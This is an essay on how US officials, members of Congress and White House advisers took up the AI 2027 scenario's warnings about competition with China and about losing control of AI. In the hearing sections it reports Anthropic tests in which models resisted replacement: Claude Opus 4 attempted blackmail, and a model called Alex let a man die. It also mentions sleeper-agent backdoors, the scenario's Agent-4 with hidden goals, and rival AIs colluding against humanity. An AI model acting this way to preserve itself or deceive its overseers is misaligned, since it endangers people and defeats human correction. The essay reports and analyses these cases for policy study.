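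Let *p* be the chance that the United States loses control if it races. If racing is otherwise sure to keep the country in the lead, racing is worth 1 − *p*.

Suppose that pausing removes the American risk completely but creates a chance, *q*, that China takes the lead. If China does take the lead, let *r* be the chance that it then loses control of its own AI. Pausing is worth

(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)*d*.

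The first part covers the case where America keeps its lead. The second covers the case where China takes the lead and stays in control. If China takes the lead and loses control, the value is 0, so that case adds nothing. Pausing is better than racing when this sum is greater than 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

*p* > *q*[1 − (1 − *r*)*d*].

Suppose two officials fear China equally. Both think there is an even chance that China would take the lead during an American pause (*q* = 0.5), and both put a low value on a world led by China (*d* = 0.2). Each thinks the two countries are equally likely to lose control of their AI, so *p* equals *r* for each official. They disagree only about how high that risk is.

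| Official | Risk of losing control (*p* = *r*) | Chance China takes the lead (*q*) | Value of racing | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A, if China is verifiably pausing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Official A should race and Official B should pause. With these values of *q* and *d*, the better choice changes from racing to pausing when the risk of losing control reaches about 44 per cent. But if Douthat asked them his question, both officials would have good reason to ask whether China would pause too, because both need to know *q*.

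Vance's question does not show which message he absorbed, because we would expect it both from someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and from someone who thinks it is barely dangerous. Official A took in the warning about losing control of AI and puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, but would race anyway. A third official, who took in almost none of the warning and puts the chance at 2 per cent, would also race and might also ask about China.

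His word "enslaved" may be more informative about *d*, since it suggests he thinks a world dominated by Chinese AI would be worth very little. That view makes a pause less attractive, whatever he thinks about the risk of losing control. If Official A valued a Chinese-led world at 0.8 instead of 0.2, the threshold for pausing would fall to 22 per cent, and the same 30 per cent risk would justify a pause.

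The calculation also shows why people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is can support the same pause, provided inspectors confirm that China has stopped. That confirmation would lower *q*, the chance of China taking the lead. Official A would prefer to pause once *q* dropped below about 35 per cent. If *q* fell to zero, pausing would be better for anyone who saw any risk of losing control, even the official who put that risk at 2 per cent.

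In these terms, an official who looks for ways to verify a Chinese pause is trying to lower *q*, while one who only asks about China is treating *q* as fixed.

Vance's answer also left out *r*, the chance that China would lose control of its own AI. If China's behavior doesn't change, a higher *r* makes pausing slightly worse for America, because a Chinese lead is then more likely to end in disaster. But a higher *r* also gives China a reason to stop, as it does for the General Secretary in AI 2027. An official who took the warning about losing control seriously might have asked whether Beijing could also come to fear it.

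Racing might not keep America in the lead, which would strengthen the case for a pause. But a pause would delay any benefits of AI, and it would remove the danger only if researchers used the time to fix the problem.

### What Vance said in 2026

Later interviews gave Vance several chances to say if he had become more worried about losing control of AI or more interested in getting China to stop. On 19 May 2026, exactly a year after the conversation in Rome, a reporter asked him whether the government should require a review of new AI models. According to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), he replied that President Trump wanted America to win the AI race "against all other countries in the world". He also wanted to protect people's data and privacy, and accepted that AI had "some downsides". He thought the administration had found the right balance between safety and innovation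 but would have to keep working on it.

Six days later Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching), on AI and human dignity. It was close to the moral leadership Vance had hoped for from Rome. Vance told NBC News that it sounded "very profound", though he had read only "bits and pieces" (America Magazine, 2026). He particularly approved of Leo's attempt to rethink the Church's doctrine on when a war is just in light of new weapons.

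In the same interview, NBC News' *Vance calls Pope Leo's AI warnings 'profound'*, Vance said that "if we make it through this successfully" it would be largely because of moral leadership from the pope and the Church. This is one of his strongest public hints that AI might go badly wrong on a large scale, but he explained it in terms of how people treat each other, the skills workers will need and how countries will fight wars. The encyclical called for restraint in developing AI, though not for a halt to progress, and Vance did not say whether the United States should slow down. NBC News linked his more sceptical tone to polls showing that voters were worried about AI, which would explain the change even if the scenario had not influenced him.

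He was firmer about weapons. He told Air Force Academy graduates that week that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Particle.news' *Vance* reports that he described the transformation of warfare as his main worry about AI. His demand for human control is narrower than the warning in AI 2027, because it concerns who decides to kill someone in battle, not whether people can still correct or switch off an AI that has its own aims. A government that met this demand would at least avoid handing its weapons to AI, one of the mistakes in the race ending.

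Douthat interviewed Vance again in June 2026, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. They discussed the pope and Vance's new book about his faith, but AI did not come up. Vance said "I'm not a commentator" and described his job as giving the President his honest opinion in private and then defending whatever the President decides. If that is accurate, his public remarks about winning the AI race are good evidence of the administration's position but weaker evidence of his own.

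Much of the interview was about a peace deal with Iran that Vance had helped negotiate. He said Iran would get economic benefits only as it changed its behaviour, and that America would have to verify Iran's compliance. A conditional pause in AI would rest on the same principle. Vance accepts that principle for enriched uranium, but in his remarks on AI he does not propose trying it with China.

A few days later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his ideas might translate into policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily, co-director of an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, who said he was not surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on jobs and that no country seemed to have one. In both Paris and Rome, Vance had spoken most confidently about jobs.

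In early September Vance told a Christian podcaster, Bryce Crawford, that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he was uncomfortable about a burial ceremony people had held for a retired AI model, and thought asking AI for marriage advice was "kind of satanic". He had described the same worry about chatbots and human relationships to Douthat in 2025, in milder language.

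On 14 September 2026, reporters asked Vance about the danger of AI and about calls to pause, the closest thing to a repeat of Douthat's question. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the heads of leading AI companies had backed a coordinated slowdown, which Trump rejected because of the competition with China. "It's something that we're concerned by", Vance said, but he wanted to "regulate smartly". He then pointed to China and said America had to stay ahead. He was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

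Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, presented Vance's remarks as a refusal. The quotations in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) are milder. Vance neither endorsed a pause nor explicitly ruled one out.

Vance's position on pausing had changed very little in sixteen months and, if anything, had hardened. In Rome he asked whether China would pause, but in September 2026 he said "we know" that China was engaged in a long-term AI race, which treats its behaviour as settled. He had some grounds for pessimism, since that June Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, had seen "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. But Vance did not say that he wanted such an agreement, or what it would take to get one.

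Vance's remarks reflect AI 2027's message about competition much more clearly than its warning about losing control of AI, and he believed the competition message before he read the scenario. The best evidence that the warning reached him is still his "I don't know" in May 2025. He has since called AI dark, profound and dangerous in war, but in those remarks he did not say how likely he thinks an American company is to lose control of what it builds.

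## Members of Congress on automated AI research, June to September 2025

At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran asked what the United States should do about AI that carries out AI research. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody at the hearing mentioned AI 2027. The members' remarks are evidence of how they handled the scenario's ideas twelve weeks after it came out, but they don't show who had read it.

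The committee's job is to examine competition with China, and the hearing's full title ended "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Members who talked about winning the race were keeping to the subject, so their remarks are weak evidence of what they feared most. Remarks about losing control of AI are more informative because members had to raise the topic themselves or take it up from a witness.

### What the witnesses told them

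Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar contest for economic, military and political advantage, which he wanted America to win. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He proposed a classified programme to measure that risk. He also suggested narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent and the two sides could work out how to verify a deal.

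Beall's distinction between two races lets a legislator accept both the competition message and the warning about control. It is harder to act on, because both races use the same chips, companies and researchers, so a government that slowed the second would probably slow the first as well.

Beall's written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was blunter than his spoken opening. It says that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that America may need a treaty, both of which he left out when he spoke. It also warns of "an existential crisis", which he shortened to "a crisis" in his spoken remarks.

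Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a message that suited the committee better. In his spoken remarks and in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said America had to win the race but also had to get safety right. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) had previewed the argument that morning. Clark thought companies might be able to build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Those dates are close to the scenario's, but before the scenario appeared, the head of Anthropic was already forecasting AGI within a few years.

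Clark's main example of AI misbehaving was a test by his own company, Anthropic. It gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional firm and let it read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude attempted blackmail by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He then told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", and his first recommendation was to tighten export controls on chips.

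The third witness was Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. He said that America could fail in two ways, either by letting its fears slow it down until China overtook it or by carelessly letting China steal its inventions. He did not list losing control of AI as a way to fail.

### Moran's red line

Moran first asked Clark for the most important thing America was not doing to win the AI race, and Clark said electricity. Moran then said that programmers no longer write each rule, as they did for older software, because a modern AI system in effect writes its own. He said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how the United States could best "harness" automated AI research while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

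Moran warned about control in his preamble, but his question was about competition and took for granted that America should use AI that does its own research. If such AI may act in ways nobody can control, someone ought to ask whether America should use it, and under what conditions.

Clark replied that intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out whether Chinese AI could do such research. He added that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. In the scenario, OpenBrain makes almost exactly this mistake with Agent-4, but Clark was describing Anthropic's own test and did not need the scenario to think of it. He finished by presenting safety as a matter of competition too, saying that a country that neglected the safety of automated research would "lose the race".

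Moran asked Beall what red line America could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall answered that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and do not really understand how they work. He said the danger starts when an AI can take control of its own destiny and build its successors, and that the government has to be involved in testing at that point. Moran "absolutely" agreed that this was a critical red line. He said it reminded him of the days when America established itself as a superpower, and repeated that the country had to win the race.

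It is unclear what Moran was agreeing to. He had asked for a line that China must not cross, and Beall gave him one that applies to any AI, including an American one. If automated research is dangerous in itself, winning the race means reaching the danger first. Moran's comparison suggests that he was still thinking about who would win.

Moran kept working on the subject. By July 2026 he had introduced a bill on reporting AI safety incidents (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) and another on shutting down dangerous AI, which his Democratic co-sponsor, Lieu, announced (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

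### Winning, and what safety might cost

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took superintelligence more seriously than most officials do. He said America's highest strategic priority should be pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the first country to reach superintelligence "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. He asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought it was partly misleading, because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but he agreed that the country should prioritize energy and computing power.

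Torres spent most of his remaining time on electricity. He said China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, compared with a little over 50 in the United States, and Congress was about to repeal most clean energy tax credits.

Torres believed that superintelligence is possible, but drew the opposite conclusion from people who worry about losing control of AI. They often hope that politicians who come to believe in superintelligence will share their worry. Torres expected the leading country to gain a decisive advantage, which AI 2027 also predicts. But Torres assumed that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to use it, which nobody can in AI 2027's race ending.

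Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, was openly alarmed and suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He thought America had to win, and he asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad. Safety and speed seemed to him to be in conflict, so he also asked how likely it was that getting safety right would make America lose the race.

Clark told Johnson that there was no such trade-off so far. He said that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that safer AI would likewise help American companies sell more of it. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then put the question to Mahnken, who answered, "Absolutely". Mahnken worried more that America would not go fast enough. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

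The comparison with cars works for faults that customers notice, because a business will pay more for a reliable product. It doesn't apply to the OpenBrain committee's decision about Agent-4, where no customer is asking for a delay. Clark's answer meant that Johnson didn't have to say what he would give up.

Clark was less sure of it later in the hearing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the riskiest uses of AI should have to pass some form of third-party check. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible, and that it was too early to decide because the tests did not yet exist. He hoped to have standard tests within a year.

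### Blackmail tests and the AGI Safety Act

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. The idea that his computer could use his banking data against him disturbed him, and he asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. He thought Chinese models were the greater danger because Americans would not hear about similar behaviour in them.

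Dunn seems to have noticed that publishing a test in which a model attempted blackmail does not stop the next model from doing so. He asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had shown it was possible to hide such a "sleeper agent" in a model, and that one of his teams would need about a month to test for it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn said. He then asked Mahnken what to watch for in Chinese AI, and did not return to the American model that had alarmed him.

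Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, went furthest in proposing a rule. In his opening statement he played a film clip, which he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, of people fighting a rogue AI army. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but said that neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it is safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans.

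Afterwards, Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. Alex let Kyle die when it had the chance. Clark said the company puts its models in extreme situations to study what they do. Krishnamoorthi pressed him until he confirmed the result.

Krishnamoorthi's rule applies to both countries, which is unusual for this committee, but it has two weaknesses. First, nobody had a reliable way to show that an AGI was aligned, so a strict reading might have banned AGI altogether. Second, the rule covers release, but in AI 2027, Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain, so a law that applied only when a company offered a model to the public would come too late.

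The AGI Safety Act does not appear to have got beyond the announcement. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a LessWrong post asking for help with the bill, says that Krishnamoorthi had not yet introduced it, and no later introduction is widely known. Krishnamoorthi spoke about both safety and competition, but the bill he introduced on the day of the hearing was about competition. The No Adversarial AI Act, which he introduced with the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

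### Loss of control in any country

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for power grids. She then said she wanted to raise something "a bit existential". She told Beall that his testimony made clear superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced. Beall had used that word in his written statement but not in his opening remarks, which suggests that she or an aide had read the statement.

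Tokuda asked whether Americans should also worry that China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, which would affect everyone even if America managed its own well. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

Tokuda's question is much closer to the plot of AI 2027 than anything Vance said in Rome, where he did not consider that China might fail to control its AI. The question allows for both the United States and China losing control, as they do in the race ending, but not for an alliance between their AIs.

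She had run out of time, so she asked the panel to answer in writing, and Moolenaar agreed. The published transcript has no answer below her request.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, got only slightly further with his call for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. His reason differed from Tokuda's, since he thought Americans would follow such rules anyway and that "the concern is China". Mahnken told him the world was very far from any such agreement. Beall said America needed to know what it wanted on three matters: the balance between nuclear powers, weapons that choose their own targets, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out just after Beall said that superintelligent AI might be as far above humans as humans are above snails. Moulton asked Clark to reply in writing as well, and Clark's *Questions for the Record* (2025), submitted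 on 10 September, opens with Moulton's question about norms for military AI.

### How the 14 speakers divide

Sixteen members attended and 14 spoke. The table sorts them by their own remarks, not the witnesses'. "Competition" means a member said, or took for granted, that America must stay ahead of China in AI. "Control" means a member raised the possibility of an AI acting against the wishes of its makers or users. "Other" means neither.

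| Member | Party and state | Reading | Deciding remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar | Republican, Michigan | Competition | A new Cold War with AI at its centre |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat, Illinois | Both | Rogue AI army; China's push to dominate AGI |
| André Carson | Democrat, Indiana | Other | Deepfakes and information warfare |
| Darin LaHood | Republican, Illinois | Competition | Whether state AI laws hold America back |
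| Neal Dunn | Republican, Florida | Control | Blackmail test; AI that changes its behaviour |
| Seth Moulton | Democrat, Massachusetts | Competition | America has to win, then set norms |
| Dusty Johnson | Republican, South Dakota | Competition | Whether safety costs speed |
| Ritchie Torres | Democrat, New York | Competition | Manhattan Project for superintelligence |
| Ashley Hinson | Republican, Iowa | Competition | Chinese copying and espionage |
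| Shontel Brown | Democrat, Ohio | Competition | Trained workers as a way to win |
| Zach Nunn | Republican, Iowa | Competition | Chinese battle-planning AI and foreign markets |
| Jill Tokuda | Democrat, Hawaii | Both | Loss of control by any country; keeping America's edge |
| Nathaniel Moran | Republican, Texas | Both | Automated research; the race with China |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat, California | Other | Third-party checks; jobs for graduates |

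Eleven of the 14 members voiced the competition message, and four voiced the control warning. Two of those four were Republicans and two were Democrats, so party does not explain the difference. Some cases are close. Brown mostly asked about jobs, and Johnson was plainly frightened but did not say that an AI might escape anyone's control. A looser rule that counted any concern about dangerous AI would move Johnson and Moulton to "both". A stricter rule that required a member to say American AI could be dangerous in this way on a large scale might leave only Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda as voicing the control warning.

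No member proposed that America slow its AI development, even on the condition that China do the same. Krishnamoorthi's ban on releasing unproven AI came closest, since it might have delayed American companies regardless of what China did.

### How observers judged the hearing

People who follow AI risk were pleasantly surprised. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. It said the hearing had naturally focused on beating China, but that members had also paid real attention to safety. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, called the hearing the most AGI-serious discussion in the history of Congress.

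Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was more divided. He thought most of the discussion assumed that what mattered was whether democracies won. He praised Moran's question as progress despite the obsession with China, and was grateful for Tokuda's, though he found it odd that she had left superintelligence until last. He was hardest on Clark, who in his view said many helpful things but kept holding back when members gave him a chance to say how serious the danger was. Clark's exchange with Dunn supports this criticism, because Dunn was worried and asked a direct question, and Clark, who knew more about the experiment than the other witnesses, told him not to worry.

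Short quotations from the hearing can mislead in either direction. Transformer quoted Johnson's remark about frightened members as a sign of awareness, but stopped just before he concluded that America had to win. It also quoted Krishnamoorthi's rule for American and Chinese AI, while Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* left out the rule and quoted his warning about China's push to dominate AGI. Both outlets quoted Krishnamoorthi accurately, but their readers would have formed opposite ideas of what he wanted.

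### The September hearing

The committee's remit might explain why China took up so much of the June hearing. As a rough check, a House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation held a hearing on 17 September. Nobody mentioned AI 2027 there either, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave members a fuller account of automated AI research than anyone had in June. He cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled every four to seven months for six years. The latest model could do work that takes an engineer two hours and 17 minutes, so after two more doublings AI could complete tasks that take longer than a full working day. AI was also starting to help build its successors. Hammond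 expected at least one sudden leap in ability once AI was better at AI research than the best humans. He did not know where the process would stop, since shortages of computing power, data and energy might limit it.

His argument has the same structure as the feedback loop in AI 2027, including the limits on that loop, but he cited Clark's testimony to the China committee for the dates. Witnesses who quoted each other were bringing these ideas to Congress, so a member could have learned all of them without reading the scenario.

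Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who was chairing, asked how long it would be before "AI is creating its own AI". Hammond leaned towards 2029. She asked what worried him most about that moment, and he said that people might lose control, either of the AI itself or of how widely powerful abilities spread. Mace took up the second possibility, imagining AI hacking every system and power grid in the world at once, and Hammond talked about students breaking into their school's computers. In her second round of questions, she asked how to stop China from getting chips, whether China was America's greatest threat, and what would happen if America failed to outpace it.

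Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, took the idea of takeoff from a much older source. He read out a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention people needed to make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence about the last invention, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

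Burlison then compared AI to the tractor, which made each farmer more productive but still needed a farmer. The comparison doesn't fit the passage he had just read from Good, whose machine would leave human intelligence far behind. Burlison later asked how anyone could give an AI values when people cannot agree on what free speech means. Hammond said this was an unsolved problem, and that the difficulty would be getting autonomous systems to follow human values reliably. Burlison moved on to privacy.

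Other members who heard the forecasts turned to different subjects. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said Hammond had predicted the "singularity", the point at which AI builds its own successors, for 2026, though Hammond had just called that date aggressive. McGuire asked mostly about energy. When another witness mentioned the environmental damage from building data centres too fast, McGuire said, "I want to win". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, kept to job losses, which he had seen at a job fair in his district. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked about jobs and the chips America buys from Taiwan.

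Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told members that she was far more sceptical of AGI and existential threats because too little was known. She wanted Congress to concentrate on consumer protection and workers. No witness had taken that position in June.

Hammond recommended research into controlling AI and understanding how it works, and said that companies were investing too little in it. But when he spoke of the need to "buy time" with China by denying it advanced chips, he meant time to rebuild American industry. Nobody on the subcommittee asked him about using that time for safety work instead.

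Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* observed that ten years earlier nobody in Washington would have taken a forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seriously. The article discusses what such a forecast would mean for Taiwan and the chip trade, but omits Hammond's remark about losing control. Congress had become more willing to believe that powerful AI was close, and both members and reporters mostly thought about it in terms of the existing rivalry with China.

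### Did any legislator name AI 2027 in 2025?

Vance had come close to naming the scenario in public, but no member of Congress is widely known to have done so that year. The closest connection is a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced on 12 June 2025. Kokotajlo said that his team had advised her office during drafting and tentatively endorsed the result, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

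The RISE Act would protect AI developers from some civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, a developer would have to publish an account of its model's training data, tests and known failures, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would have 30 days to update these after a change. Kokotajlo thought 30 days might be too long in a crisis. He also worried that companies would redact too much, or keep their instructions secret and accept the lawsuits.

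Lummis presented the bill as a matter of professional responsibility. Her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), says that doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers must still check what an AI tells them. But the bill's text also mentions the possibility of AGI and superintelligence, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported. That wording may have come from Kokotajlo's team, but an aide could as easily have taken it from the AI companies, which use both terms.

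Lummis's office had spoken to the AI 2027 team, and there is no evidence that the members at either hearing had. That contact does not show that she accepted the team's warning. Publishing a model's instructions would let outsiders see what the developer wanted the AI to do, but not whether the AI had developed other goals, as Agent-4 does in the scenario.

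## White House advisers and orders, 2025 to 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto in 2025 and the President's main adviser on AI. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that the most alarming forecasts had already failed. Members of Congress, meanwhile, were becoming more willing to believe that powerful AI was close. Within a year the administration was asking to examine powerful AI models before their release, though Sacks still objected to rules for AI companies.

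### Sacks's argument against a rapid takeoff

Sacks thought the pessimists were predicting that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He listed three developments that did not fit this prediction in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). The leading models scored similarly on benchmarks. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new release, which he thought would be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also specialising in areas such as coding or maths, whereas under the theory one AI would be best at everything.

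David Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing hard and none was in control. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Fortune (2025) summarised his view of the economy as competitive, decentralised and still driven by people.

Sacks did not name AI 2027 in the post, and his evidence came too early to count against it. In the scenario, AI makes research only 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and progress accelerates sharply in the second half of 2027. The scenario also implies that several companies would have similar models in August 2025.

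Similar models today do not rule out a large gap later, either. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. At the ordinary pace of research, that lead amounts to two months of progress. If AI makes the leader's research 25 times faster, as it does by August 2027 in the story, the same two-month lead amounts to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or just over four years, and the two companies' models are no longer alike.

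Newer evidence supports one part of Sacks's case and undermines another. No company has pulled far ahead of the others. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied with Anthropic's on an index of many benchmarks, about a week after Anthropic's had set the record. But AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is the first step of the process Sacks thought had been disproved. Using METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup at Anthropic at a factor of 1.7. That is far short of a takeoff, but the early stage of a takeoff would look like this too, and Sacks gave no way in his post to tell it from ordinary progress.

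His argument is weakest where he treats competition between AIs as a form of safety. Competition does stop one company from gathering all the power, a real danger that AI 2027 also warns about. But it does not help if every company trains its models in much the same way and ends up with the same flaw. Clark had told Congress two months earlier that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in the blackmail tests. In AI 2027's race ending, two rival superintelligences make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

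Sacks rejected the premise of the warning about losing control of AI, but he held firmly to the view that America must win the AI race. In January 2026, he said that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). Yet his idea of how to win differed from the one in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, told readers who cared most about the race to enforce the chip sanctions. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press comment, credits Sacks's advice for Trump's decisions to lift export controls on AI chips and to threaten states that passed their own AI laws. If the White House had taken its view of the race from AI 2027, it would probably have kept the export controls.

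### Krishnan's complaint and Ball's connection to Kokotajlo

The clearest reaction to AI 2027 from a White House adviser came from Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy alongside Sacks, and it concerned the scenario's dates. After Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Krishnan had noticed and was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had called the scenario fiction and thinly argued when it came out, and in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* he was pleased to be joined in criticizing it.

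Krishnan's annoyance suggests that he treated the scenario as a prediction about a particular year, but it is little evidence of whether he believed the warning. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI because of how companies train their models, and that reasoning is equally good or bad whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2032.

Dean Ball had a closer connection with Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025 and drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving in August. In October 2024 he and Kokotajlo had published an article in *TIME* arguing that AI companies should be more open. They wanted companies to disclose what their unreleased systems could do, publish the rules they trained models to follow, and explain why they considered their systems safe. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers. Ball,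 unlike Kokotajlo, was generally sceptical of AI regulation. They agreed on transparency even though they disagreed about how much danger there was. At least one White House adviser was therefore familiar with Kokotajlo's concerns from before AI 2027 was published.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its opening lines describe a race for global dominance in AI and compare it to the space race. Michael Kratsios directed the office that led the work, and his staff drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, more than two weeks before AI 2027 came out, so none of the comments could have relied on the published scenario.

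Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. But one passage, which could have been written by a safety researcher, acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan then calls for a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack.

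These are the tools that OpenBrain lacks when it has to decide about Agent-4. The plan gives a different reason for wanting them, which is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Military officials who want dependable weapons and researchers who fear an AI takeover could therefore support the same funding.

The plan gives the main role in evaluating AI models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI was to examine the most powerful models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was also to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan has no instructions for the government if an American company finds that its own AI is working against it, and no provision for slowing AI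 development.

The plan therefore includes research that would be useful to someone who accepted the warning about control, though its strategy assumes the message about competition. AI 2027 could have influenced the passage on interpretability research, since Ball had earlier worked with Kokotajlo. But AI companies and academics were already routinely asking for such research, and no detail in the passage links it to AI 2027.

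### What changed in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration reversed part of its position. Its main steps were these:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Is it compulsory? | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access to models | No | Misuse, especially hacking |
| 12 June | Export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models | Yes | Foreign access, judging by the law used |
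| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No | Safety in general |
| October | Instruction to report rogue behaviour by AI | Unclear | Models acting without permission |
| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors and internal controls | No | Safety in general |

The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public as too dangerous. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House that had set out to free AI from government and was now preparing to be its gatekeeper. Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune* the next day, noted that officials were close to adopting policies they had criticised under President Biden.

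The administration reportedly debated the order for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump pulled one version over worries that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Those worries helped to weaken the order. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm.

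According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may offer the government early access. The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which can be before its public release. New Space Economy (2026) notes that the order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory scheme.

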